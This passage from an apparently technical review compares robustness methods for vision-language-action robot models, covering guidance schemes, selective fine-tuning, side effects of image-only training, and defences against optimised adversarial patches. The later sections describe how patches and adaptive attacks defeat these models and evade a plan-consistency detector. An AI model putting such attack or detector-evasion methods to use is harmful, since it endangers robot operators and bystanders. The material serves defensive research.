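Guidance is better at stopping the wrong task than at producing the right one. With the second model, π0.5 carried out the old task 24.7 points less often, down from 60.9% of attempts to 36.2%, but it completed the requested task only 8.5 points more often. In the remaining attempts, it presumably completed neither task. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't supply a skill the model lacks.

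A few extra demonstrations helped more than guidance did. On four requests to a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts when it had no demonstrations of them, and guidance raised this to 8. With two demonstrations per request, it succeeded in 22 attempts without guidance and 30 with it. Guidance also increases the time per chunk from about 80 to 130 milliseconds, and the second model nearly doubles the memory needed.

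None of this protects the model from a misleading instruction. If a typing error shifts $a_{\text{cond}}$ by some amount, CAG shifts the final action by $\omega$ times that amount.

### The direct route and the route through the image

CAG treats the instruction's influence as a single quantity. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this influence has two parts in π0.5, which can pull the arm in opposite directions.

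Information from the instruction can reach the action expert directly or through the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time in scenes where the requested object had swapped places with another, and counted how often the gripper first closed on the requested object.

| Routes left open | Closes on the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Both | 29 |
| Direct only | 0 |
| Through the image only | 64 |
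| Neither | 4 |

The route through the image helps the robot find the object where it is now, while the direct route pulls the arm toward where the object stood in training. In the original scenes these are the same place, so ordinary LIBERO tests don't reveal the conflict. Blocking the direct route in those scenes made almost no difference, and the gripper still closed on the right object in 199 of 200 attempts.

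Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), strengthens the first route and weakens the second while flow matching turns noise into a movement. At each step, the network normally computes a direction $v$. PSG computes it twice more. For $v_{\text{no name}}$, the main camera's image positions can't take in the words that name objects. For $v_{\text{no direct}}$, the action expert can't take in the instruction directly. The differences measure what each route contributes:

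$$v_g=v-v_{\text{no name}},\qquad v_d=v-v_{\text{no direct}},\qquad \tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d,$$

with $a=5$ and $b=1$. The guided direction $\tilde v$ replaces $v$ for the arm's movement but not for opening and closing the gripper.

Here is one step with invented numbers. Positive values point towards the object's new position and negative ones towards its old position.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
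|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direction $v$ | | −0.20 |
| Without object names in the image route | | −0.26 |
| Without the direct route | | −0.05 |
| Effect through the image $v_g$ | −0.20 − (−0.26) | +0.06 |
| Direct effect $v_d$ | −0.20 − (−0.05) | −0.15 |
| Guided direction $\tilde v$ | −0.20 + 5 × 0.06 − (−0.15) | +0.25 |

With ten steps in total, this step changes the movement by +0.025 instead of −0.020. Guidance on the whole instruction would have made the result worse. If the two effects add up, the instruction contributes −0.09. Applying the CAG formula with $\omega=1.5$ to these directions adds another half of that, −0.045, so the movement becomes −0.245, which is further towards the old position.

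Zhang and colleagues compared PSG with the training-free version of CAG on the same π0.5 model. The table shows task success in percent.

| Test | Unguided | CAG | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |
| Moved objects, Object suite | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Moved objects, three suites | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| New requests, LIBERO-PRO | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| New requests, three LIBERO-CF suites | 12.3 | 17.9 | 18.2 |
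| Changed layout, LIBERO-Plus | 85.8 | 75.9 | 82.5 |

The two methods handle new requests about equally well on LIBERO-CF. When objects move, only PSG helps, and it reduces performance on the original tasks much less. Its settings may be slightly overfitted to these tests, because Zhang and colleagues chose $a$ and $b$ on 11 development tasks with starting positions that also appear in the evaluation. This overlap is unlikely to explain a 24-point gain on the Object suite.

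PSG can only amplify information that the model already has. It brought the gripper to the moved milk in 46 of 50 attempts, while the unguided model never reached it. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name hardly directed π0.5's attention to the right object. When the direct route was blocked, π0 never closed the gripper on the moved object. Distance also matters. For targets more than 30 cm from their usual place, PSG raised the share of first gripper closes that were on the target from 24% to 50%, but task success only from 6% to 13%.

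Zhang and colleagues tested PSG with moved objects and new requests, but not with perturbations such as blurred images or misspelled instructions. Because PSG multiplies the effect through the image by five, it would also amplify any error that noise introduces through the image.

### Which parts need to change after a known shift?

The methods so far fix in advance which path to alter. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, measured which parts of a model change most when it adapts to new conditions. They fine-tuned one part $r$ at a time, kept the rest frozen, and computed how far its weights moved relative to their original size:

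$$\rho(r)=\frac{\|\theta^{(r)}_{\text{new}}-\theta^{(r)}_{\text{old}}\|}{\|\theta^{(r)}_{\text{old}}\|}.$$

In five models, including OpenVLA-OFT and π0, adapting to a new visual appearance mainly changed the weights of the image encoder. Adapting to new instructions mainly changed the language backbone, and adapting to new objects mainly changed the image encoder and the action head. This fits the idea of treating image and instruction problems separately, by component. But Syed and colleagues acknowledge that a large change in a component's weights doesn't prove that the component had to change. In OpenVLA-OFT, images also pass through the language backbone, so adapting it to new wording can affect how the model processes images.

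To avoid fine-tuning every part separately just to find out which one matters, Syed and colleagues estimate a score $D(r)$ between 0 and 1 for each part. They need only ten observations from the new setting, without demonstrated actions. The score combines how much a part's internal activity differs from stored examples with how strongly its weights affect the output. The estimated ranking of the parts agreed closely with the measured one (median rank correlation of 0.91).

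The score then determines how many new weights each part gets. Syed and colleagues add these weights with LoRA, where a higher "rank" means more weights. In deployment, the rank is 32 times the score, rounded down, so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give ranks of 28 and 6. A part that scores below a threshold stays frozen. They then fine-tune as usual on demonstrations from the new setting.

On a physical arm given new instructions, the selective method succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for fine-tuning the whole model. It trained 0.04% as many weights, or about 3 million for a model with 7 billion. This shows that training far fewer weights can give useful performance, but with 30 attempts each the margin of error is about 23 percentage points, too wide to show that the two methods are equally good. In five further scenes without retraining, the selective method succeeded in 11 to 23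 of 30 attempts and full fine-tuning in 2 to 11, possibly because full fine-tuning overfitted to the few dozen demonstrations.

This is adaptation to a known shift rather than robustness to an unknown one. The algorithm doesn't need a label for the shift, such as "new wording", but it needs observations and demonstrations from the new conditions before the robot starts work. When a typing error or a smear on the lens appears suddenly, there is no chance to collect them first.

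### How late can image and instruction meet?

The image and the instruction have to interact somewhere, so complete separation can't be the aim. The open question is whether they should interact early, in the vision-language part of the model, or late, in the part that produces the action.

Yin and Zhang's results with SmolVLA seem to favour combining image and instruction early. Success on LIBERO-Para was 13.49% when they added T5's output late, at the action expert, and 49.12% when they added it early, in the language positions of the vision-language part, so that it could interact with the image first. They conclude that the late version lacked visual grounding. But according to their results table, the late version also kept the original instruction in the model's original language path, while the early version replaced it with "perform the task". In VLA-Adapter, that replacement alone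 made the difference between failure and success, so it could explain much of the difference here too.

Yin and Zhang's own small model, ParaVLA, encodes the instruction with T5 and the images with DINOv2, and combines the two only in the action expert. It succeeded in 92.0% of attempts with the original wording and 91.0% with one handwritten paraphrase per task. On the harder and more varied LIBERO-Para it reached 72.51%, close to π0.5's result, with about a tenth of the parameters. Combining image and instruction this late can therefore work, at least for the ten tasks of the Goal suite. However, Yin and Zhang found that a larger image encoder didn't bring the improvement they expected from a larger vision-language model.

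Separate encoding isn't enough by itself. Replacing T5 in ParaVLA with the language part of SmolVLA's backbone, while keeping the rest of the design, lowered success with paraphrased instructions from 91.0% to 41.0%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from T5 giving similar encodings to sentences with similar meanings.

A more serious doubt about the late designs is that they could pass LIBERO-Para by linking each instruction code to a memorised position, because the benchmark changes the words but leaves every object in its usual place. The direct route in π0.5 does this, and PSG suppresses that route. A code that stays the same under paraphrasing could even make the robot return to the memorised position more reliably.

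Yin and Zhang don't report testing GSR or ParaVLA with moved objects, and Zhang and colleagues don't report testing PSG on LIBERO-Para. Running all three on the same tasks, with original and paraphrased instructions and with objects in their usual and new places, would show whether a model can become more stable under rewording without losing the ability to find moved objects.

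## What does protecting one input do to the rest?

Training a model to cope with one kind of perturbation can improve its robustness to others, reduce it or leave it unchanged. When researchers tuned the visual part of X-VLA on images from moved cameras, its success rate with such images rose from 19.6% to 89.0%. Its success rate with reworded instructions fell by 6.6 percentage points, although the part that processes instructions stayed frozen.

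### Editing the image before the model receives it

*Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduced BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"), which protects a model from visual clutter without changing its weights. While the robot runs, BYOVLA finds image regions that are irrelevant to the task, checks which of them affect the model's actions, and uses automated image editing tools to alter only those regions. On physical robots, distracting objects and backgrounds reduced success by up to 40%, but models using BYOVLA nearly kept their normal performance.

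Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA on π0 under their 17 disturbances. Average success under the six image perturbations rose by 4.0 points, but almost all of this came from dead pixels, where success rose from 20.8% to 43.1%. The average gain over the other five was only 0.3 points, because losses of 7.5 points under colour jitter and 4.2 under shifted images nearly cancelled the gains under noise, rotation and blur. π0 already succeeded in 93.1% of attempts with irrelevant objects nearby, so the test left little room to measure how much BYOVLA helps with clutter, the problem it was built for.

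Guo and colleagues report an average change in success of 0.0 points across the remaining 11 disturbances. Success fell by 0.9 points under action noise, but rose by 0.9 under perturbed instructions and by 0.5 under changes to the environment. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

With OpenVLA, by contrast, BYOVLA raised success by an average of 7.1 points on perturbed instructions and 4.2 points on perturbed images. Success rose by 10.4 points when the instruction had a new sentence structure and by 13.3 points when it contained typing errors and stray remarks, but fell by 2.5 points with synonyms. BYOVLA never alters the instruction, so any real benefit must come through the image. Perhaps the model follows a muddled instruction more reliably when the image contains fewer distracting objects. Guo and colleagues conclude that visual robustness doesn't carry over to other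 inputs, which fits their π0 results better than their OpenVLA results.

BYOVLA is also slow. It takes more than nine minutes per attempt, 50.6 times as long as RobustVLA, because it has to run the robot's model several times to find the sensitive regions and repeatedly call other large models to edit them.

### Training on inputs or on actions alone

Guo and colleagues also trained π0 with each of RobustVLA's two added loss terms alone, one for action noise and one for perturbed inputs. The table shows how much each version changed π0's success rate, in percentage points.

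| Disturbance | Action noise only | Perturbed inputs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.0 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Action: uniform noise | +3.8 | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Action: Gaussian noise | +4.9 | +0.5 | +4.6 |
| Action: bias | +21.9 | +14.0 | +19.3 |
| Action: random flips | +4.2 | +1.3 | +6.0 |
| Action: spikes | +6.8 | +1.0 | +8.0 |
| Image: Gaussian noise | +4.3 | +43.1 | +42.4 |
| Image: dead pixels | +20.0 | +70.0 | +73.0 |
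| Image: blur | +0.4 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Image: colour jitter | −7.8 | −3.0 | +7.8 |
| Image: rotation | −9.2 | +20.7 | +21.1 |
| Image: shift | −11.4 | +14.6 | +18.1 |
| External force | +1.9 | +0.8 | +3.7 |
| Irrelevant objects | −1.9 | −3.2 | +1.1 |
| Lighting | +0.3 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Instruction: lexical | +2.8 | −1.0 | +12.6 |
| Instruction: syntactic | −0.7 | −2.4 | +9.2 |
| Instruction: adversarial prompts | −3.5 | −7.0 | +1.0 |

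Guo and colleagues say that robustness aimed at one modality can also benefit others, and cite the 20-point gain on dead pixels after training on action noise alone. That gain is an exception. Performance improved under five of the 11 input disturbances and worsened under six, with an average change of −0.6 points. Apart from dead pixels, the largest gain was 4.3 points, under image noise. Performance fell by more than seven points under each of colour jitter, rotation and shifted images.

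Training on perturbed inputs alone helped against every kind of action noise, but the gain was large only under a constant bias. Guo and colleagues suggest that varied inputs prepare the model for unfamiliar situations caused by wrong movements. This explanation fits the result for a constant bias, which keeps pushing the arm away from the demonstrated paths. It fits the results for flips and spikes less well, because these also put the arm in unfamiliar positions, yet the gains were at most 1.3 points.

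Training on perturbed inputs alone lowered success on all three instruction perturbations, by an average of 3.5 points, even though those inputs included reworded instructions. Training on action noise alone lowered success by 0.5 points, while training on both raised it by 7.6 points.

Guo and colleagues don't explain why the two terms would help only together. The bandit rule, which picks the perturbation for each step, may have picked instruction perturbations more often when the second term was present. The difference could also come from chance variation between training runs, since Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs of these versions.

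These experiments separate inputs from actions but not images from words, because the input term covers both.

### Training against rewording alone

In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made only the instruction side of a model more robust. The model answers questions about pictures and doesn't control a robot. It receives an image, a question and an instruction about how to format the answer. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on an automatic check of the answer.

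The PIRL method trains on five wordings of the formatting instruction. It also searches for small shifts in that instruction's embeddings that lower the reward, and penalises the model if its output changes as a result. The image and the question stay the same throughout. The reward also distinguishes a wrong answer from an answer in the wrong format.

The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy for the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first column is the average over seven benchmarks when the formatting instruction is reworded. The second is for one benchmark, DocVQA, after changes that included the document's layout.

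| Training | New wording | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | −20.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −2.9 | −22.8 |
| The same, with five wordings | −1.1 | −21.2 |
| PIRL | −0.1 | −20.5 |

PIRL almost eliminated the drop in accuracy under new wording, but on altered documents it lost about as much accuracy as the untrained model. Tang and colleagues think the document changes alter the task, so the 20-point drop doesn't measure robustness alone. Still, the comparison between methods doesn't suggest that training on wording helped much with altered documents.

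Ordinary reinforcement learning was meant to make answers more accurate, but as a side effect it made the model more sensitive to wording than it was before training.

An ablation on three exam benchmarks shows a similar pattern. Under new wording, the average change in score ranged from −2.3 to +0.6 points, depending on which parts of PIRL were active. Under broader changes to the questions and images, every version lost an average of 17.5 to 18.4 points. One benchmark dominates that average loss because its test turns multiple-choice questions into open ones, and every method did badly on it. Adding the search over embeddings to the varied wordings and the new reward made no detectable difference.

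### Training the visual part of five robot models

In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment for robots, training only on images and then testing on words. They separated the training by component, tuning the visual parts of five VLA models while the language backbone and action module stayed frozen. They then tested how this affected the models' robustness to seven kinds of change.

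The experiments started from published models already fine-tuned on LIBERO. Each training run used LoRA to train the model's image encoder and the connector that passes its output to the language backbone. The training data were LIBERO-Plus demonstrations with either moved cameras or noisy images, and each run lasted 12,000 steps, with 32 examples per step. Each tuned model and its original were then tested on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus attempts, which used different instances of the perturbations from those in training.

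For each kind of change $d$, let $\Delta_d$ be the success rate after tuning minus the rate before. If $t$ is the kind targeted in training, the average side effect is

$$G^{\text{off}}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d\neq t}\Delta_d.$$

The worst side effect is the lowest of the same six values. Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested every model on 2,000 ordinary LIBERO attempts. In the table, the "before" and "after" columns give success rates in percent for the targeted perturbation, and the other columns give changes in percentage points.

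| Model | Trained on | Before | After | Mean elsewhere | Worst elsewhere | Reworded instructions | Clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Camera | 55.2 | 94.5 | +1.4 | −2.8 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | Camera | 70.7 | 92.7 | −0.3 | −3.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | Camera | 80.8 | 83.4 | −5.2 | −12.4 | −5.8 | −0.3 |
| NORA-1.5 | Camera | 6.0 | 34.7 | −10.1 | −17.8 | −11.9 | −13.4 |
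| X-VLA | Camera | 19.6 | 89.0 | −4.6 | −10.7 | −6.6 | −3.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Noise | 72.8 | 92.6 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| π0.5 | Noise | 86.5 | 96.7 | −1.3 | −4.1 | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | Noise | 93.7 | 91.8 | −2.5 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| NORA-1.5 | Noise | 16.0 | 61.3 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| X-VLA | Noise | 60.9 | 93.7 | −2.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −1.1 |

Success on the targeted perturbation rose in nine of the ten cases, but the average side effect was negative in eight. In six of those eight, the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below zero. Only OpenVLA-OFT with camera training has an interval entirely above zero.

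The side effects also occur between the two image perturbations. After camera training, four of the five models did worse on noisy images, with X-VLA losing 10.7 points. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, gained 7.9 points.

InternVLA-A1.5 already handled moved cameras and noise well, so it had little to gain from training on them. Its success on the perturbation it was trained on changed so little that the difference could be chance, while its overall success fell by 4.2 points with camera training and 2.6 with noise training. Training a model this robust on one more perturbation can do more harm than good.

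### Why would image training affect instructions?

Reworded instructions account for 1,537 of the 10,030 attempts. Success on them fell in nine of the ten cases, by an average of 3.7 points, although neither training set targeted language. The interval for the change in success lies below zero in six cases, two each for InternVLA-A1.5, NORA-1.5 and X-VLA.

Some of this loss reflects a general decline, since a model that has become worse at moving the arm will also fail more often when the instruction is reworded. The ten cases lost an average of 2.5 points on clean inputs, which leaves 1.2 of the 3.7 points unexplained. NORA-1.5 with camera training lost even more on clean inputs than on reworded instructions. Its success with rewording fell most on the longest tasks, from 74.9% to 43.6%, as expected if the model had become less precise in general.

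InternVLA-A1.5, by contrast, lost 0.3 points on clean inputs and 5.8 on reworded instructions when given camera training. This may be because its frozen language backbone had learned to match words with the old image features. Once training changes those features, the match may still work for familiar wording but fail more often for unfamiliar wording. Nobody has tested this directly. Subtracting the clean loss is also only a rough correction, because a model can score near 100% on easy attempts despite losing precision that matters on harder ones.

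OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with reworded instructions was about the same after camera training as before. This was also true on the Goal suite, where the model needs the instruction, with 58.0% success before training and 59.0% after. The Goal result matters because the model often ignores instructions, so a steady success rate overall could be a misleading sign of robustness.

The contrast between models is probably not due to chance in one training run. Xu, Chen and colleagues repeated camera training with three random seeds and tested on 560 attempts. The average side effect ranged from −4.0 to −7.1 points for X-VLA and from +1.2 to +3.8 points for OpenVLA-OFT.

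The cause of the contrast is unclear. Models with a larger share of their weights in the visual part tended to have worse side effects (rank correlation −0.70). With only five models, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance nearly one time in four.

### Three attempts to limit the damage

One possible remedy is to train on more kinds of perturbation. Xu, Chen and colleagues trained the same visual weights for the same number of steps on the full LIBERO-Plus training set, which covers every kind of perturbation in the test except starting pose and object layout. All five models did better overall than with camera or noise training alone. The change in overall score ranged from −2.1 points for InternVLA-A1.5 to +13.6 for X-VLA, but every model still got worse on at least one kind of perturbation.

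The second remedy needs no further training. It averages the visual weights from before and after camera training:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ the model is the original, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the fully tuned one.

The third remedy, adapted from a method called DELTA, discourages the visual features from changing during training. A frozen copy of the original visual part processes the same moved-camera images, and the loss becomes

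$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{action}}+\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}a_c e_c.$$

Here $e_c$ is the mean squared difference between the tuned and original features in channel $c$, and $C$ is the number of channels. The weight $a_c$ is larger for channels that affect the action loss more.

Xu, Chen and colleagues tried the second and third remedies on two models with camera training. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points.

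| Model | Method | Moved camera | Mean elsewhere | Reworded instructions | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Ordinary tuning | +69.4 | −4.6 | −6.6 | +7.0 |
| X-VLA | Averaged weights, α = 0.75 | +59.8 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| X-VLA | Preserved features | +62.7 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +10.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary tuning | +39.3 | +1.4 | +0.1 | +7.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Averaged weights, α = 0.75 | +36.9 | +2.3 | +0.7 | +7.9 |
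| OpenVLA-OFT | Preserved features | +13.6 | −23.1 | −27.2 | −16.6 |

Averaging the weights reduced side effects in both models but also reduced the gain with moved cameras. Preserving features worked even better for X-VLA but badly hurt the performance of OpenVLA-OFT, which lost 37.8 points under new backgrounds alone.

Preserving features reduced the gain with moved cameras, probably because the original model often fails on moved-camera images. The DELTA-style penalty keeps the features of each such image close to those the original model computes for the same image. The defence that Xu, Koh and colleagues used against patches instead pulls the features of a perturbed image towards those of the clean image.

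The damage elsewhere is harder to explain. A very strong penalty would leave the visual part almost unchanged and so should reduce side effects. The damage therefore suggests that the training itself went wrong for OpenVLA-OFT. Xu, Chen and colleagues gave the penalty the same weight in both models, although OpenVLA-OFT's learning rate was five times as high, and they report no other weights. The remedy failed badly with these settings, but it might still work on this model with others.

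The results also depend on which visual weights are trained. When Xu, Chen and colleagues trained only X-VLA's connector, success with moved cameras rose by 36.5 points and success with reworded instructions fell by 13.3 points. Training only the image encoder gave the full 69.4-point gain with moved cameras and a 4.9-point loss with reworded instructions. With OpenVLA-OFT, training both parts gave the best overall result.

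### What a fair report includes

A report on a defence needs success rates with and without it on clean inputs, on the perturbations it targets and on those it doesn't. X-VLA's camera training raised success by 69.4 points on the perturbations it targeted and by 7.0 points on average over all attempts, but neither figure shows the loss of 10.7 points on noisy images. STRONG-VLA's overall average is similarly hard to interpret because it combines large gains on perturbed text with small ones on perturbed images.

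Whether a side effect matters depends on how often the robot meets each condition. Suppose the camera has moved in a share $q$ of attempts and all other inputs are clean. The defence raises overall success if

$$q\,\Delta_{\text{target}}+(1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}}>0.$$

Camera training raises X-VLA's score by 69.4 points when the camera has moved and lowers it by 3.8 points otherwise, so it is worthwhile if the camera has moved in more than about 5% of attempts. For NORA-1.5, the gain is 28.7 points and the loss is 13.4, which puts the threshold at about 32%. Calculating these thresholds requires both the gain and the loss. They are only illustrative, because LIBERO-Plus left out many of the easier variants.

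The untargeted results should cover images and instructions separately and give the worst case as well as the average. They should also include requests for a different task, which VLA-Retain lacks. For methods such as BYOVLA, the report should also give the added running time. All of this is easier to check with results for individual attempts, which Xu, Chen and colleagues have published for every run they report.

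## Do the defences hold against optimised attacks?

Four defences published in 2026 restore much of the success that VLA models lose to optimised patches in the camera's view. One such patch reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO's Spatial suite from 78% to 0%, and a defence that checks the image against the robot's joint sensors raised it to 64%. But only two of the four have been tested against patches optimised against the defence itself, and all four protect only the image.

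### Why withstanding noise proves little

*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) compares random noise with optimised changes to pixels across the whole image. It tests OpenVLA-OFT and two models that reason before acting: DeepThinkVLA, which writes a plan in words, and RD-VLA, which refines an internal representation in repeated passes. The table gives LIBERO success rates in percent.

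| Model | Clean | Random noise | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

(RD-VLA's one-step result comes from images optimised against DeepThinkVLA.)

The attacks could shift each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 51 levels. OpenVLA-OFT therefore tolerates large random changes but fails under much smaller optimised ones.

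Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. OpenVLA-OFT looks more robust than DeepThinkVLA under the one-step attack, but less robust under the ten-step attack. OpenVLA-OFT kept a 95.5% success rate under an attack that used no gradients and only 100 queries to the model, but a high success rate may only mean that the attacker's search was too limited.

Training on corruptions may not help against optimised patches either. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on images with photometric corruptions, which alter light and colour. They switched to the retrained weights shortly after a patch began to affect the robot. The robot then completed 7.7% of attempts on the Long suite and 21.4% on Goal, the same as without the training. The same amount of training on patched images raised these rates to 41.0–48.7% on Long and 84.5–88.1%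 on Goal. Each run had only 26 attempts on Long and 28 on Goal, but the differences are large.

Xie and colleagues tested STRONG-VLA on preset corruptions and fixed injected sentences, not on attacks optimised against the trained model. Their results apply to those disturbances and perhaps similar ones. How STRONG-VLA would perform against an optimised patch or instruction remains unknown.

### Attacking the defended model

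Patches made for the original OpenVLA-OFT overstated how well encoder retraining protects it. An adaptive evaluation avoids this by letting the attacker study the defence and search again. If $f$ is the original model and $f_D$ the complete defended system, the attacker replaces the first of these problems with the second:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_D(x+\delta),y\big).$$

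As in adversarial training, $\delta$ is a permitted change to the input and $L$ is the resulting error. If the defence includes a detector, the attacker also penalises changes that the detector flags.

A defence that works against ordinary attacks can fail against one designed to evade it. Trinh and colleagues built a detector that checks whether DeepThinkVLA's movement agrees with its written plan. Its AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.996 when they corrupted the plan without regard to the detector. Under an adaptive attack, which takes the detector into account, the AUC was 0.493, no better than guessing (0.5).

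They also combined this detector with one for unusual actions. At a matched false-alarm rate, no weighting of the two detectors raised success under the ten-step attack above the undefended model's.

### Patches in the robot's workspace

An attacker who can't alter the camera's signal may still be able to leave a printed pattern on the table. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), printed patches reduced a physical robot arm's average success over three tasks from 72% to 23%. Each task had 100 trials per condition, with varying object positions and camera viewpoints.

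The attacker doesn't need to know the robot's whole movement in advance. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the first 40 frames of a simulated attempt, then required one fixed patch for the rest. The attacker also had access to information from inside the model. The reported attack success rates against OpenVLA ranged from 71.7% on Goal to 89.7% on Object.

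These rates should be read with some caution. Wang, Han and colleagues define attack success as the share of attempts that fail. OpenVLA fails almost half of Long tasks without any patch, but one of their comparison attacks scores only 12.0% on Long when optimised on ten frames, so the measure must differ from a plain failure rate in some way.

### The harm can outlast the patch

Removing a patch does not undo the movements it has already caused. Wu and colleagues measured this lasting harm by saving the simulator's state during an attack, removing the patch and letting OpenVLA-OFT continue with clean images. This separates the effect of having the patch in view from the effect of ending up in a bad position.

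They compared the optimised patch with a random patch of the same size and with artificial errors in the robot's actions. The artificial errors were as large as those the patch caused, but always pointed in one randomly chosen direction. The table shows the percentage of attempts on Long that still succeeded after the disturbance ended. Time is counted in chunks of eight actions from the point where the patch first had a sustained effect.

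| Disturbance removed after | Optimised patch | Action errors of equal size | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 chunks | 77.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 |
| 1 chunk | 70.7 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| 2 chunks | 64.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 5 chunks | 36.2 | 87.0 | 95.7 |

The robot completed all of these attempts when undisturbed. After five chunks, which last only two seconds, it recovered from the optimised patch in just over a third of attempts. The rate on Goal fell similarly, from 96.8% to 39.3%.

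The comparison with artificial errors shows that neither the size of the wrong movements nor a constant direction explains the harm. Wu and colleagues couldn't identify what does. No object left the workspace, and every failure came from running out of steps, so some of these robots might have finished with more steps. The experiments covered one type of patch in simulation.

A defence therefore has to act quickly. Wu and colleagues also trained an adapter, a set of added weights, on states that attacks had led to. When the adapter was switched on after one chunk, with the patch still in view, the robot completed 47.4% of attempts on Long and 88.1% on Goal. Switching it on after five chunks lowered those rates to 20.5% and 39.3%.

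### Retraining the encoder to keep attention on the task

Structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), the defence from Zhang and colleagues, separates robustness training by component, because it changes only OpenVLA's image encoder. As in the encoder retraining by Xu, Koh and colleagues, a frozen copy of the original serves as a reference. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{feat}}+\mathcal L_{\text{att}}+0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{geo}}.$$

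$\mathcal L_{\text{feat}}$ keeps the image embeddings close to those of the reference. $\mathcal L_{\text{att}}$ compares how the tokens that produce the action distribute their attention over the image, since a patch can draw that attention away from the gripper and the target. $\mathcal L_{\text{geo}}$ preserves the similarities between parts of the image, with more weight on the parts relevant to the instruction.

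Zhang and colleagues then optimised a new patch against the retrained model. OpenVLA had failed every attempt under their attack before retraining, but now succeeded in 71.4% of attempts on average, though only 43.2% on Long. Its success rate without an attack fell only slightly, from 76.8% to 76.5%. The attention term matters most, since removing it cut success under the patch on Spatial from 83.0% to 12.5%.

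This adaptive test is narrow because the new patch had the same objective as the old one. That objective was largely to attract the attention of the action tokens, which SARF trains the encoder to prevent. An attacker who knew this could target the robot's actions directly. Zhang and colleagues also tested patches of that kind, but they describe only their own attack as re-optimised.

SARF's advantage over the encoder retraining of Xu, Koh and colleagues is also less certain than it looks. All 20 figures given for the older defence on clean images, random patches and three earlier attacks match those originally published to one decimal place. Zhang and colleagues probably copied them, so the two defences may not have been tested on the same patches.

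On the physical arm, SARF raised average success against a printed patch from 23% to 65%. Both tests used the same patch, which was not made for the retrained model. There is no result for SARF on the arm without a patch.

### Checking the image against the joint sensors

A patch can change where the arm appears to be in the model's image features, but it can't change what the joint sensors measure. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) uses this difference to detect attacks without retraining the model.

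They first calculate where the arm should appear in the image from the joint readings, the arm's dimensions and the camera's known position. They then compare each image patch's features with typical features of the robot and of the background. This gives every image patch $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ that is high if it looks like part of the robot, and all the weights add up to 1. The mismatch is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^2},$$

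where $d_k$ is the distance from image patch $k$ to the nearest place where the robot should be.

In a hypothetical example, 95% of the weight lies where the robot should be and 5% lies four image patches away, so $D=\sqrt{0.05\times 16}\approx 0.9$. If an attack shifts 60% of the weight to a spot ten image patches away, $D$ rises to about 7.7. Once $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the parts of the image that contribute most to the mismatch and hides them from the image encoder's attention layers until $D$ falls or the defence reaches a limit.

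The 64% success rate on Spatial was measured under VLA-Hijack, an attack that suppresses the robot's own features. Across all four suites, the defence raised OpenVLA's average success under this attack from 2.0% to 62.3%, while average success without an attack stayed at 68.0%. On a physical arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. The defence raised successes with a patch to 16 of 20.

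Wang, Xu and Li tried two adaptive attacks. One preserved the robot's features while disrupting the action, and the other directly reduced $D$. Both attacks did less harm as they put more weight on evading the defence, until they were about as weak as a patch of random noise. They were variants of a single attack, tested with OpenVLA on Spatial only.

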